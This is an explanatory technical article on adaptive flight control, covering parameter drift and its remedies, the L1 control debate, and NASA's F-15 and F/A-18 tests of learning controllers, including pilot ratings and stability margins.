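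Control engineers still use the numerical example from this work as a benchmark. The designer believes that the plant is

y′ = −y + 2u

and wants it to follow the reference model yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3r. But the control signal actually passes through a further lag before it reaches the plant:

y′ = −y + 2v, where v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u

For slow signals, v is u delayed by about 0.13 seconds, which seems negligible in a plant that takes a second or more to respond. The ideal feedback gain is 1 and the loop stays stable up to a gain of about 17, so a fixed controller would have a large margin. At the stability limit, the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the frequency at which the plant and the neglected lag together delay the signal by half a cycle.

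In the best-known run, the command is r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). No choice of gains lets the plant follow the reference model at that frequency, so the error never disappears. The controller keeps adapting to that error, and the loop eventually becomes unstable.

Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to the adaptation law, which multiplies the error by another signal and accumulates the product. If both signals contain a sine wave at the same frequency and in step, their product contains sin², which averages one half instead of zero, so the accumulated total grows for as long as the sine wave lasts. They proved that an error of fixed size can in this way make a parameter grow without limit, and called this property infinite gain.

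They described two ways in which this causes instability:

- **A command at the wrong frequency.** The adaptive part of the loop feeds the sine wave back with a steadily increasing strength. If the rest of the loop delays it by half a cycle, the loop becomes unstable.
- **A persistent disturbance at any frequency.** Even a constant offset keeps the error from reaching zero, so the gain drifts upwards until the loop excites the unmodelled dynamics. The faulty sensor in the example above fails this way.

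They considered the disturbance more worrying, because designers can restrict commands but cannot isolate an aircraft from every disturbance. They gave the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity as an example. In a linear loop with fixed gains, a small disturbance causes a small error and does not affect stability. They concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

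The examples are sound, but the conclusion applies only to the algorithms of the time, which had no protection against drift. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) treats the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and includes it among several failures that theorists have since learned to explain and avoid.

One of these concerned the MIT rule, an early method that changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error. It worked in some tests and failed in others for no obvious reason. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the controller only has to learn one number, by which it multiplies the pilot's command, and the plant consists of two one-second lags in a row. For a constant command r, the MIT rule is stable only if

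g·r² < 2

With g = 1, the controller learns correctly when the pilot commands 1 and goes unstable when the pilot commands 1.5. If the plant had only one lag, there would be no limit on the size of the command. A tester who tried only small commands would approve a controller that fails on larger ones.

Anderson also points out that a model of a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers. In the example plant, a delay of 0.2 seconds hardly matters at a gain of 2.4, so a model without the delay fits the measurements well, but at a gain of 7 the delay determines whether the loop is stable. An adaptive controller can therefore learn an accurate model while flying gently, calculate a more aggressive control law from it, and lose control.

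### Bursting

Drift does not always end in a crash. In some systems, long quiet periods alternate with short, violent oscillations, which engineers call bursting.

It happens when the signals in the loop carry too little information to determine the parameters. In the version of the example where the controller learns both the feedback gain k and the command gain l, every pair with l = k − 1 gives zero error under a constant command of 1, so noise can push the parameters along that line without any visible effect. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the loop becomes unstable once k passes 7.2. The resulting oscillation is varied enough for the controller to relearn better gains. If it does so in time, the loop settles, the signals lose their variety and the drift starts again.

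A long record of quiet flight is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller is safe, because quiet flight is when its parameters drift. Engineers can prevent bursting by keeping the signals persistently exciting or by stopping adaptation when they are not. Constant excitation would make the flight uncomfortable for passengers, and stopping adaptation requires a reliable test of when to stop.

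### Changes to the learning rule

Most remedies add something to the adaptation law to stop the drift. The table shows each remedy applied to the faulty-sensor example, starting from a gain of 2.41 with g = 1. In every law, e and x are the values the computer measures.

| Remedy | Adaptation law | What the gain does |
|---|---|---|
| None | k′ = g·e·x | Passes 7.2 after about 2 h 13 min and keeps rising |
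| Dead zone, threshold 0.1 | k′ = g·e·x if the error exceeds 0.1, otherwise 0 | Stays at 2.41 |
| Leakage (σ-modification), σ = 0.01 | k′ = g(e·x − σk) | Settles at 1.75 |
| Error-scaled leakage (e-modification), σ = 0.01 | k′ = g(e·x − σ\|e\|k) | Settles at 3.70 |
| Projection, limit 5 | k′ = g·e·x, but 0 if k is at the limit and would rise | Reaches 5 after 34 min and stops |
| Normalisation | k′ = g·e·x/(1 + x²) | Drifts almost as if there were no remedy |

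**A dead zone** switches learning off while the error is small, on the assumption that small errors are mostly noise. The controller never corrects an error below the threshold. The designers must also know how large the disturbances will be. In the example, the gain can drift as far as 1 plus the sensor offset divided by the threshold. An offset of 0.7 could take it to 8, beyond the stability limit.

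**Leakage** continually pulls the gain towards zero. This limits the drift, but it also acts when nothing is wrong, so the controller loses what it has learned. Suppose the sensor is perfect and a gust knocks the plant to x = 1, with k starting at 0. The controller recovers and the gain reaches about 2.4, as before. With σ = 0.01, the gain then decays and falls below 1 after about a minute and a half, where the feedback is too weak to hold the plant. Nothing visible happens at first, because x is extremely close to zero and needs time to grow. About three and a half minutes after the gust, with no new disturbance, the leakage causes a burst in which x suddenly swings out to roughly 0.7 before learning brings it back. Smaller bursts follow, and the plant finally settles at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of zero, with the gain at 1 instead of the ideal 3.

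**Error-scaled leakage**, which Kumpati Narendra and Anuradha Annaswamy proposed in 1987, makes the pull proportional to the error. The leakage stops once the error is gone, so the controller in the gust example keeps its gain of about 2.4. But the pull is strongest when the error is largest, such as just after a failure, when learning matters most. It also biases the gain whenever some error persists.

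**Projection** keeps the gain within limits that the designers set in advance, and does not change the learning within those limits. It comes closest to the verified range that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for certification. But drift can still take the gain to the edge of the range, so every value in the range must be safe, and the range must also include a gain that works. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the designers could choose any upper limit between 3, the ideal gain, and 7.2. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at about 2.5, so no safe range includes the ideal gain and the designers would have to accept a slower reference model.

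The controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated for the X-15 has a softer version of this limit. Leakage starts only when the parameters exceed a preset size and grows with the excess. In the notation of the example, the law is k′ = g·e·x − k(1 − |k|/kₘₐₓ)² when |k| is above kₘₐₓ, and the ordinary law otherwise. This avoids forgetting in normal flight, but the designers still have to choose kₘₐₓ.

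**Normalisation** prevents large signals from driving learning too fast. It does little about drift, which comes from small signals, but it solves the problem with the MIT rule. The rule's stability condition becomes g·r²/(1 + r²) < 2, which holds for every constant command if g is at most 2. Normalisation also slows learning during a large upset. In the gust example, x peaks at 2.1 with normalisation and at 1.4 without it.

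Because the remedies address different failures, engineers combine them. Emami and colleagues report, for example, that NASA's F-15 used both dead zones and a term that shrinks the network's weights. The bounded-error proofs can, with suitable modifications, cover plants with some unmodelled dynamics, but the bounds depend on constants that designers have to estimate, such as the largest disturbance.

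### L1 adaptive control

None of these remedies resolves the conflict between fast adaptation and robustness to unmodelled dynamics. L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed in the 2000s, puts a low-pass filter between the learning and the actuators, which passes slow changes in the command and removes fast ones. Its advocates say designers can then make learning as fast as the computer allows and set robustness separately by choosing the filter. Hovakimyan calls this "separation between adaptation and robustness".

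To apply it to the example, rewrite the plant as

x′ = −2x + u + h

where h is the whole difference between the plant and the reference model. Here h happens to be 3x, but the controller does not know that. The computer runs a predictor, which is a copy of this equation with an estimate of h in it, and corrects the estimate rapidly whenever the prediction and the measurement disagree. A controller without a filter would cancel h immediately by commanding u = 2r − h. The L1 controller approaches that command gradually:

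u′ = c(2r − h − u)

The constant c is the filter's bandwidth, and a larger c lets faster changes through.

Now suppose the estimation is so fast that it is practically perfect. From the plant equation, h = x′ + 2x − u. Substituting this into the filter equation cancels u on the right-hand side, and integrating gives, apart from a constant,

u = −c·x + 2c × (accumulated value of r − x)

The delay that this loop tolerates depends on c and no longer on the adaptation rate. It is about 0.21 seconds for c = 4 and 0.13 seconds for c = 10. In the ordinary adaptive controller, the delay tolerance of the final loop falls towards zero as the adaptation rate increases. The claim of separation is correct on this example, but the conflict now arises in the choice of filter, because a larger c cancels disturbances faster and tolerates less delay.

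The critics' main objection is that nothing in the formula for u is learned. It describes a proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest fixed designs, with constant gains c and 2c. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley argued in 2016 that adaptation is therefore unnecessary in L1 control, and that engineers could build the fixed controller directly. In 2014, a group including Petros Ioannou, Annaswamy and Narendra argued that the filter adds lag to the loop and can make both tracking and stability worse than in an ordinary adaptive controller with the established modifications. They also warned that very high adaptation rates cause numerical problems.

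Advocates of L1 control reply that it is designed to behave almost linearly, because this makes the response predictable and lets engineers calculate margins. They add that it also applies to nonlinear and time-varying plants, for which the equivalent fixed controller is less obvious than in a one-state example.

The critics are right that the example needs no learning, which affects how much to expect from the method. But a controller that behaves almost like a fixed one is much easier to certify than one whose gains depend on its history.

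But an L1 controller requires designers to bound the uncertainty in advance. For the example plant x′ = a·x + u, it is stable only if c is greater than a. An ordinary adaptive controller has no such limit in theory, because its gain rises until it is high enough. With c = 4, the L1 controller can stabilize the plant if damage raises a to 3.9, but not if damage raises it to 5, however fast the controller learns.

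## What happened when NASA flew a learning neural network on an F-15?

The learning network helped when NASA made an F-15 less stable, but gave mixed results when NASA froze one of the aircraft's tail surfaces. With the frozen surface, learning made the nose respond faster, but one pilot unintentionally rocked the aircraft from side to side while trying to hold formation. NASA then redesigned the learning, and the new version handled the same failure better.

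### A first generation that only watched

The Intelligent Flight Control System programme ran from 1999 to 2009 on one aircraft, an early two-seat F-15 with tail number 837. It had canards (small extra wings ahead of the main wing) and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so software could change how it flew. *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, lists the partners. NASA's Dryden centre ran the flight tests, its Ames centre developed the control concepts, Boeing wrote the flight control software, and the Institute for Scientific Research in West Virginia wrote the neural network software. Three universities also took part.

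The first generation used indirect adaptation. A network trained before flight held the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients, such as how strongly a change in angle of attack pitches the nose, and the controller calculated its gains from them. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), this network flew 15 times in spring 1999 without learning in the air. Some pilots called the result "a bit sloppy", FlightGlobal reported. Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, attributes this to the training data, which was for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until the flights were over.

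When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the mistake in place to see whether online learning could find it. They added an algorithm that estimated the coefficients from the aircraft's motion, and a second network that learned the corrections and stored them by flight condition. Both ran in flight in the summer of 2003, but the controller did not use their output.

The estimator originally estimated 26 coefficients, but it soon ran into the problem of persistent excitation. A pilot's command moves several control surfaces together, and the algorithm could not separate their effects. Engineers cut the list to 13 coefficients and flew an automatic 15-second manoeuvre that moved each surface at its own frequency. Two runs of the manoeuvre gave nearly equal corrections for the effect of angle of attack on pitch, 0.0025 and 0.0024, each more than half the original value. The corrections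 for vertical force agreed less well, with one changing from 0.0017 in the first run to 0.0030 in the second.

Williams then put the corrections into a simulation, and the predicted pitch handling improved by more than two points on test pilots' ten-point scale. The first-generation flights did not test this prediction, because the learned corrections never controlled the aircraft.

### How the second-generation controller worked

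The second generation used direct adaptation and first flew on 13 January 2006 (Rhoades, 2009, *NASA #837 Tribute*). *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes the controller, which repeated the following steps 80 times a second.

It started with the reference model, which for roll was

p_ref′ = (K × stick − p_ref)/τ

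where p_ref is the desired roll rate. K sets the roll rate that a given stick position eventually produces, and τ sets how quickly the roll builds up. The pitch model was second-order, which let designers choose a natural frequency and damping that pilots like.

The next step, dynamic inversion, worked out which control surface movements would produce the desired response. The computer held a simplified model of the aircraft:

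x′ = Ax + Bu

The matrix A describes how the aircraft's own motion affects it, and B describes the effect of the control surfaces. Solving for u gives the surface command that should produce a commanded acceleration x′_c:

u = B⁻¹(x′_c − Ax)

With a perfect model, the aircraft would follow the reference exactly, but damage makes the model wrong. NASA simulated two failures and named each after the matrix it changed, calling reduced stability an A-matrix failure and a frozen control surface a B-matrix failure.

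Error feedback corrected part of the mismatch. An ordinary three-term controller turned the error between the desired and measured rates into a correction, U_dd.

The neural network dealt with what was left. Its output U_ad entered the commanded acceleration with a minus sign:

x′_c = x′_ref + U_dd − U_ad

Each axis had its own network, with six weights for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. NASA called the type "sigma-pi", because it sums products of inputs and weights. The full version also multiplies the inputs by one another, but NASA left those terms out so that the network would learn faster and be easier to analyse. The seven pitch weights were:

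| Weight | Input it multiplies | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| WQ1 | Pitch command, including error feedback | Strengthen or weaken the whole pitch command |
| WQ2 | Current pitch error | Adjust the response to that error |
| WQ3 | Accumulated pitch error | Adjust the response to lasting errors |
| WQ4 | Roll command | Mix roll commands into pitch |
| WQ5 | Yaw command | Mix yaw commands into pitch |
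| WQ6 | A constant | Retrim the aircraft |
| WQ7 | Angle of attack | Add a feedback path that the original controller lacked |

### The learning rule

Every weight W changed according to

W′ = −G(U_err·B_a + L·|U_err|·W)

- **G** is the adaptation rate.
- **U_err** is the learning signal, a weighted combination of the current and accumulated errors.
- **B_a** is the input that the weight multiplies. A weight therefore changes most when its input is large at the same time as the error.
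- **L·|U_err|·W** is the error-scaled leakage described earlier, which pulls the weight towards zero in proportion to the error. If the input is steady and the error keeps the same sign, the weight stops growing when its size reaches |B_a|/L, however large the error is.
- **The minus sign** matches the one in front of U_ad. If the nose rises too slowly, WQ1 becomes negative, and subtracting a negative output strengthens the command.

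Designers also limited the size of each weight and gave each one a dead zone. To set the dead zones, they flew a simulated undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres and chose thresholds 20% above the errors they saw, so that normal flying would cause no learning.

The network ran on an added computer that had no duplicate. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this made the system simpler but riskier. The main flight computers therefore limited the network's output. The paper also cites a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the network's weights stay bounded. The extra computer introduced a delay of four to five computing steps, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, according to *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken,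 Hanson and colleagues.

### How pilots rated the aircraft

Test pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), based on how well they can do a set task and how much effort it takes. Ratings below 4 are Level 1, meaning the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. At Level 2, from 4 to 6, the pilot can still do the task adequately but has to work harder. A rating of 7 falls in Level 3, where the pilot can't do the task adequately even with the most effort they can tolerate.

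The pilots also used a second scale to rate pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. When a pilot is tracking something closely, the pilot's reaction time adds a delay to the feedback loop that can destabilise it. The pilot can usually stop the oscillation by relaxing on the stick, but this is difficult during a demanding task. On this scale, 1 means no tendency to oscillate, 4 means an oscillation that does not grow, and 5 means one that grows when the pilot tries to control the aircraft tightly.

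*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the two tasks. In one, the pilot flew in formation with an F-18, moved out of position and came back quickly ("gross acquisition"), then held the position precisely ("fine tracking") by keeping a wingtip missile launcher visually lined up with an area around the F-18's canopy. The goal was to stay within that area 75% of the time. In the other task, the pilot kept a gun sight on an F-18 turning at 3g.

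### Flying with a frozen tail surface

The F-15's stabilators, the two horizontal surfaces at its tail, move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help it roll. For the test, software held the left stabilator at its normal trim position or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then moved only the right stabilator, so it produced half the expected pitching moment, and pulling the stick back caused more roll than pitch.

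NASA reported notable handling improvements in piloted simulations before the flights. In another simulation, *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (2006) found that learning cut unwanted vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40%. But that simulation replayed fixed stick movements, so it could not reveal an oscillation that depends on the pilot's reactions.

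Two pilots gave these ratings in flight for fine tracking in formation. Where pilot B rated pitch and roll separately, the table gives pitch first.

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Handling, learning off | Handling, learning on | Oscillation, learning off | Oscillation, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2 | – | 1 | – |
| Working | B | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
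| Frozen at trim | B | 4 | 4 / 7 | 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Frozen at −2° | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Frozen at −2° | B | 3 | 4 / 7 | 2 | 2 / 5 |
| Frozen at −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen at −4° | B | 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 | 2 / 2 |

The best result came from pilot A's flight with the stabilator at −2°. He reported that the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the undamaged one. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the frequency at which the nose responded most strongly had risen from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second. Near 3 radians per second, pitch commands caused about 30% less unwanted roll than without learning.

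The pitch response still fell short of the reference model, partly because the weight WQ1 had reached its limit of −0.5. According to the controller's equations, the network can strengthen the pitch command by half at that limit. The failure had halved the command's effect, so restoring it through WQ1 alone would have required a weight of about −1.

Pilot B had the opposite experience in roll. With the stabilator frozen at trim or at −2°, he rated lateral fine tracking 7 with learning on, because he kept getting into a side-to-side oscillation.

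### Tracing the roll oscillation

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a linear model of the aircraft, held them constant, and calculated how the aircraft would respond to the stick. Pilot B's two bad flights stood out because the calculated roll response dropped sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second (roughly 0.7 cycles per second), whereas a normal aircraft's falls off gradually.

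They then changed one weight at a time for the flight at −2°:

| Case | WQ4 | WP1 | Calculated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As flown | 0.33 | −0.15 | Abnormal roll response |
| WQ4 removed | 0 | −0.15 | Roll response closer to normal, but rolling causes more unwanted pitching |
| WP1 at its limit | 0.33 | −0.50 | Normal roll response |

WQ4, which mixes roll commands into pitch, was by far the largest contributor to the abnormal roll response. But it also reduced the pitching that the damaged aircraft produced whenever the pilot rolled, so the better solution was to keep WQ4 and strengthen WP1, the first weight in the roll network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no apparent drawback to doing so. In pilot B's flight at −4°, a stronger WP1 had offset a fairly large WQ4, and he had no oscillation.

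The dead zone had prevented WP1 from changing. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, so it produced large pitch errors and small roll errors. The pitch network kept learning, while the roll network hardly changed after its first adjustment to the failure. Even during the roll oscillation, every error that fed WP1 was below the dead zone's threshold. The designers had chosen that threshold to stop the network from learning small errors on an undamaged aircraft, but on the damaged aircraft it also excluded errors that the network needed to learn from. A smaller dead zone would have let WP1 change, but would also have made the network more sensitive to normal flying.

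Results on the gun-sight task were also mixed. With the stabilator frozen at trim, pilot A's rating for gross acquisition improved from 5 to 3 when learning was on. At −4°, his fine-tracking rating worsened from 4 to 5 with learning on, then improved to 3 when he flew training manoeuvres beforehand to exercise the network. Pilot B's fine-tracking ratings at −2° worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. Bomben and colleagues concluded that learning somewhat reduced the coupling between pitch and roll but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

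### Flying a less stable aircraft

The other experiment changed how the canards moved. This F-15 is unstable when they are fixed, so its software normally moves them with the angle of attack to compensate. NASA multiplied that movement by a number, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 holds the canards still, and a negative value moves them the wrong way.

The 2006 flights tested failures as strong as −0.5, and the effect was milder than the simulator had predicted. Learning improved the ratings for fine tracking in formation from 3 to 2 for pilot A and from 4 to 2 for pilot B. NASA then changed the software to allow stronger failures. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports tests down to −1.5 with learning and −1.75 without it, where the aircraft was barely stable.

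The pilots moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, a test called a frequency sweep. Bosworth combined the measured motion with a model of the controller to calculate the stability margins. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback, like the example plant that goes out of control when its gain falls below 1. The gain margin here is therefore how far the loop's gain could fall before feedback could no longer keep the aircraft stable. The last column gives the delay that the loop could tolerate, which is the phase margin divided by the frequency at which Bosworth measured it. Each cell gives the value without learning, then with it.

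| Canard multiplier | Phase margin | Loss of loop strength tolerated | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° → 47.1° | 46% → 52% | 0.24 s → 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 41.3° → 47.3° | 30% → 53% | 0.24 s → 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 27.6° → 41.3° | 25% → 41% | 0.21 s → 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 17.4° → 46.3° | 18% → 44% | 0.15 s → 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 12.4° → not flown | 7% → not flown | 0.12 s → not flown |

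At −1.5, learning raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees and more than doubled the loss of strength that the loop could tolerate. This is the strongest evidence in the programme that learning in flight can make a damaged aircraft safer. Delay tolerance improved less, and for the two mildest failures learning reduced it slightly. The network improved the margins by making the loop stronger and faster, and a faster loop tolerates less delay for the same phase margin.

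### Weights that kept moving

Before each sweep, the pilots flew a fixed series of manoeuvres, from small stick taps to 4g turns, which also trained the network. Ideally, each weight would have settled at a steady value. WQ2 came closest, and it changed roughly in proportion to the severity of the failure. WQ3 and WQ7 did not clearly settle in the more severe failures.

The frequency sweep caused some of the largest changes. No aircraft can follow a stick that moves back and forth very fast, so the sweep produced errors that no choice of weights could remove, but the network kept adjusting its weights to reduce them. Rohrs and colleagues had shown the same weakness on paper in 1982.

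At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot repeated the sweep without resetting the weights. The weights moved further, WQ1 reached its limit of −0.5, and the loop gain kept rising. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but it could tolerate less additional gain before becoming unstable, and its response began to peak at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warned that higher gain could eventually make the structure vibrate. The learning rule had no measurement of this stability margin, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only after oscillations had begun. Bosworth suggested feeding the margin into the learning, or making the reference model less demanding when the aircraft could not match it.

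Pilots rarely sweep the stick like this in ordinary flight, but Bosworth notes that gusts, a sudden swerve to avoid a collision or a sharp reaction to the failure might affect the network similarly.

The margins are also harder to interpret because the weights were changing. A phase margin describes a controller with constant gains, so Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average over the sweep, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The 46.3-degree margin therefore describes an average controller, while the real one changed throughout the measurement. He checked the method by calculating responses from the weights at different moments. The directly measured response fell between them, so the approximation was reasonable for these flights, but it cannot show how the margins would have changed after a third or fourth sweep.

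### The pilots adapted too

The pilots' ratings are harder to interpret than the margins. Only two pilots took part, and they disagreed about whether learning helped. Each usually tested a given failure only once in each condition.

The pilots also got better at flying the damaged aircraft. Pilot A rated his first attempt with the stabilator frozen at trim a 5 and complained of a "real huge PIO tendency" (pilot-induced oscillation). A fault in one of the flight control channels ended that flight before he could try the network. On a later flight, with learning still off, he rated the same failure a 3, a two-point improvement from practice alone. In the frozen-stabilator flights, switching learning on never improved a practised pilot's rating for fine tracking in formation by more than one point.

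The pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the roll that the frozen surface caused. This made the network's task harder, because when pitch and roll commands always rise and fall together, the network has less information to tell their effects apart. Similarly, the first-generation estimator could not separate the effects of control surfaces that moved together.

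Pilots flew each failure first without learning and then with it, so practice should have favoured the network. They also selected the settings themselves and knew when learning was on. The test order makes the lack of consistent improvement with a frozen stabilator more convincing, but it weakens the favourable ratings in the canard tests. Bomben and colleagues recommended bringing in guest pilots who would fly the severe failures without having practised on the mild ones.

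The failures also left little room for learning to improve handling. The project had set out to show an improvement of a full level. But the conventional part of the controller already compensated well, and once the pilots were used to the frozen stabilator, they mostly rated the handling within Level 1 or just outside it, even without learning.

Bomben and colleagues found that learning did not harm the handling of the undamaged aircraft, and that real turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. But the design needed a lot of tuning, often by trial in the piloted simulator, which they said "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". They had tuned the network for failures they knew they would fly.

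### The redesigned network

A revised network first flew on 2 September 2008, and Burken and colleagues reported the results in April 2009. They made five changes:

| Problem in the 2006 network | Change |
|---|---|
| Some inputs contained the error feedback, so they rose and fell with the learning signal | Use reference-model signals and measured motion as inputs |
| Each weight had its own dead zone, and some blocked nearly everything while others blocked almost nothing | Use one dead zone for each axis, set at 2 degrees per second for roll |
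| The yaw network learned from the rudder command, and the aircraft still slipped sideways | Learn from the sideslip error |
| The new inputs needed a higher adaptation rate, which could upset the aircraft in violent manoeuvres | Reduce the rate when the inputs are large |
| Weights could grow larger than they needed to be | Shrink every weight slightly at each step |

The first problem was the most serious. An input computed from the error usually has the same sign as the learning signal, so the weight drifted in one direction even when the errors were tiny, much as in the examples of Rohrs and colleagues. Delays made this worse because each quick stick movement produced an error that the network could not remove. The large dead zones used in 2006 were meant to limit this drift, but they also stopped WP1 from correcting the roll oscillation.

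The last change is a form of ordinary leakage, so it brings back the problem of forgetting. At 80 steps a second, for example, multiplying a weight by 0.9999 at each step would shrink it by more than a third in a minute unless new errors built it up again. Burken and colleagues concede that no principle guarantees this kind of decay will help, though it does in most cases.

They compared the two networks with the left stabilator frozen at trim:

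| | No learning | 2006 network | 2008 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest roll-rate error when banking from side to side | 14°/s | About the same or worse | 7°/s |
| Average rating for fine tracking in formation | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Halving the roll error is a substantial improvement, and average roll and pitch errors over several runs were also lower with the new network. The ratings are weaker evidence. The average of 5 for the 2006 network appears to combine pilot A's 3 with pilot B's 7, and Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data. Slides published with their paper give different ratings for side-to-side banking, where fine tracking improves from 3 to 2 between the two networks.

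All five changes flew together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The engineers also knew exactly which failure the earlier network could not handle, so the result shows that they could fix a known fault, but it is much weaker evidence about failures they had not studied. They had little time to test other failures, because the aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009, less than five months after the new network first flew.

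## Did simpler adaptive controllers do better in later flights?

Simpler adaptive controllers did about as well as the F-15's neural network in later flights, and engineers found them easier to analyse. NASA's next design learned two to four numbers, compared with 23 on the F-15, and pilots reported similar improvements in handling. But some versions worked against the pilot, and learning again made little difference when a good fixed controller could already handle the failure. The adaptive controllers that have entered service, on a guided bomb and a Moon rocket, only make corrections to a conventional controller.

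### An F/A-18 that learned two to four numbers

According to Emami and colleagues, the F-15 flights left NASA concerned about complicated designs and about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected failures. In 2009 NASA's follow-up project, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, asked universities, companies and other agencies for ideas. One resulting priority was to fly simple algorithms, because engineers would have less to verify.

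Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, identify three things that make a controller harder to check:

- Integrators, filters and divisions need special care in the code, for instance to set starting values or avoid dividing by zero.
- Tunable constants can interact in ways that designers do not foresee.
- Each input and output needs its own analysis of noise, delay and failure.

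They tried to keep all three to a minimum. Their aircraft was a modified F/A-18 whose fixed controller used dynamic inversion and error feedback, like the F-15's. The pilot could switch on learning in pitch and roll, as if activating an emergency system. NASA flew three versions of the learning. In the notation of the one-state example, and leaving out some constants, they were:

| Version | NASA's name | Numbers learned | Adaptation law |
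|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | sMRAC | 2 | k′ = g·e·x |
| Damped | onMRAC | 2 | k′ = g(e·x − ν·x²·k)/(1 + N·x²) |
| Extended | onMRAC+ | 4 | The damped law, plus d′ = g·e/(1 + N·x²) |

The simple version, the basic MRAC law from the stability proof, tended to learn too much in NASA's piloted simulator. When the pilot moved the stick quickly, or when adjusting k could not remove the error, k kept changing until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable.

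The damped version protects against this with normalisation, set by N, and with optimal control modification, the term containing ν. This term pulls k towards zero in proportion to x². Unlike ordinary leakage, the pull disappears when x is zero, so during steady flight the controller keeps what it has learned.

Tech Briefs describes ν as a trade-off between tracking and robustness, and that trade-off is steep in the one-state example. With ν = 0.2, the gain that drifted upwards because of a faulty sensor would level off at 1/ν, or 5, which is below the stability limit of 7.2. But with a perfect sensor and a constant command of 1, x would settle at 1.75. With ν = 0.02, x would settle at 1.06, but the drifting gain would not level off until it reached 50.

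In the extended version, the controller also learns a correction d for each axis and subtracts it directly from the command. This lets it respond to errors that do not depend on the aircraft's motion in that axis. The law for d mostly accumulates the tracking error, much like the integral term in an ordinary fixed controller. NASA gave d a damping term too in roll, but left it out in pitch to see whether normalisation would be enough.

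### How the pilots rated it

NASA tuned the controllers for a single speed and altitude, 240 knots at 25,000 feet, and simulated four failures there:

- **Weak pitch damping.** Air resistance to pitching fell by 80%.
- **Reversed roll damping.** The damping fell by 117%, so the air sped up a roll instead of slowing it down.
- **Roll-to-pitch coupling.** Moving the stick sideways also pitched the aircraft.
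- **A frozen left stabilator.** Software held it slightly away from its trim position.

For the last two, pilots flew behind another aircraft and kept a mark on their display lined up with its wingtip. The table gives their Cooper-Harper ratings (lower is better) for this task. The coupling ratings come from Miller's *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (2014), and the frozen stabilator ratings come from *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues.

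| Controller | Roll-to-pitch coupling, three pilots (worst rating first) | Frozen stabilator, one pilot |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Simple | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Damped | 4, 3, 2 | 4 |
| Extended | 3, 2, 2 | 4 |
| No learning, undamaged aircraft | 3, 2, 2 | – |

When the axes were coupled, the extended version brought the ratings back to those of the undamaged aircraft. The simpler versions could not represent the coupling because k depends only on motion in its own axis. They reduced the coupling slightly by making the nose less responsive to every command, but only until the pilot's next pitch command drove k back.

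The coupling test was hard for the fixed controller, however, because NASA simulated the failure by adding sideways stick movements to the pitch command that went into that controller's reference model. The model's target response therefore included the unwanted pitching, so the controller's error feedback did not correct it. The learning algorithm used a separate reference model without the fault. A fixed integral term tied to that separate model might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the flights did not include one.

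When the stabilator was frozen, the fixed controller could respond, and learning added little. A second pilot gave all four configurations the same rating. Neither pilot's ratings for moving quickly into position improved to Level 1.

Learning helped more with the damping failures, mainly in quick manoeuvres. With weak pitch damping and no learning, one pilot had to work so hard to catch the target that he lost too much airspeed to finish the task. He rated the same manoeuvre 4 with each of the three learning versions. Precise tracking hardly improved. With reversed roll damping, all three versions improved the quick manoeuvre, and the extended version also restored Level 1 handling for precise tracking.

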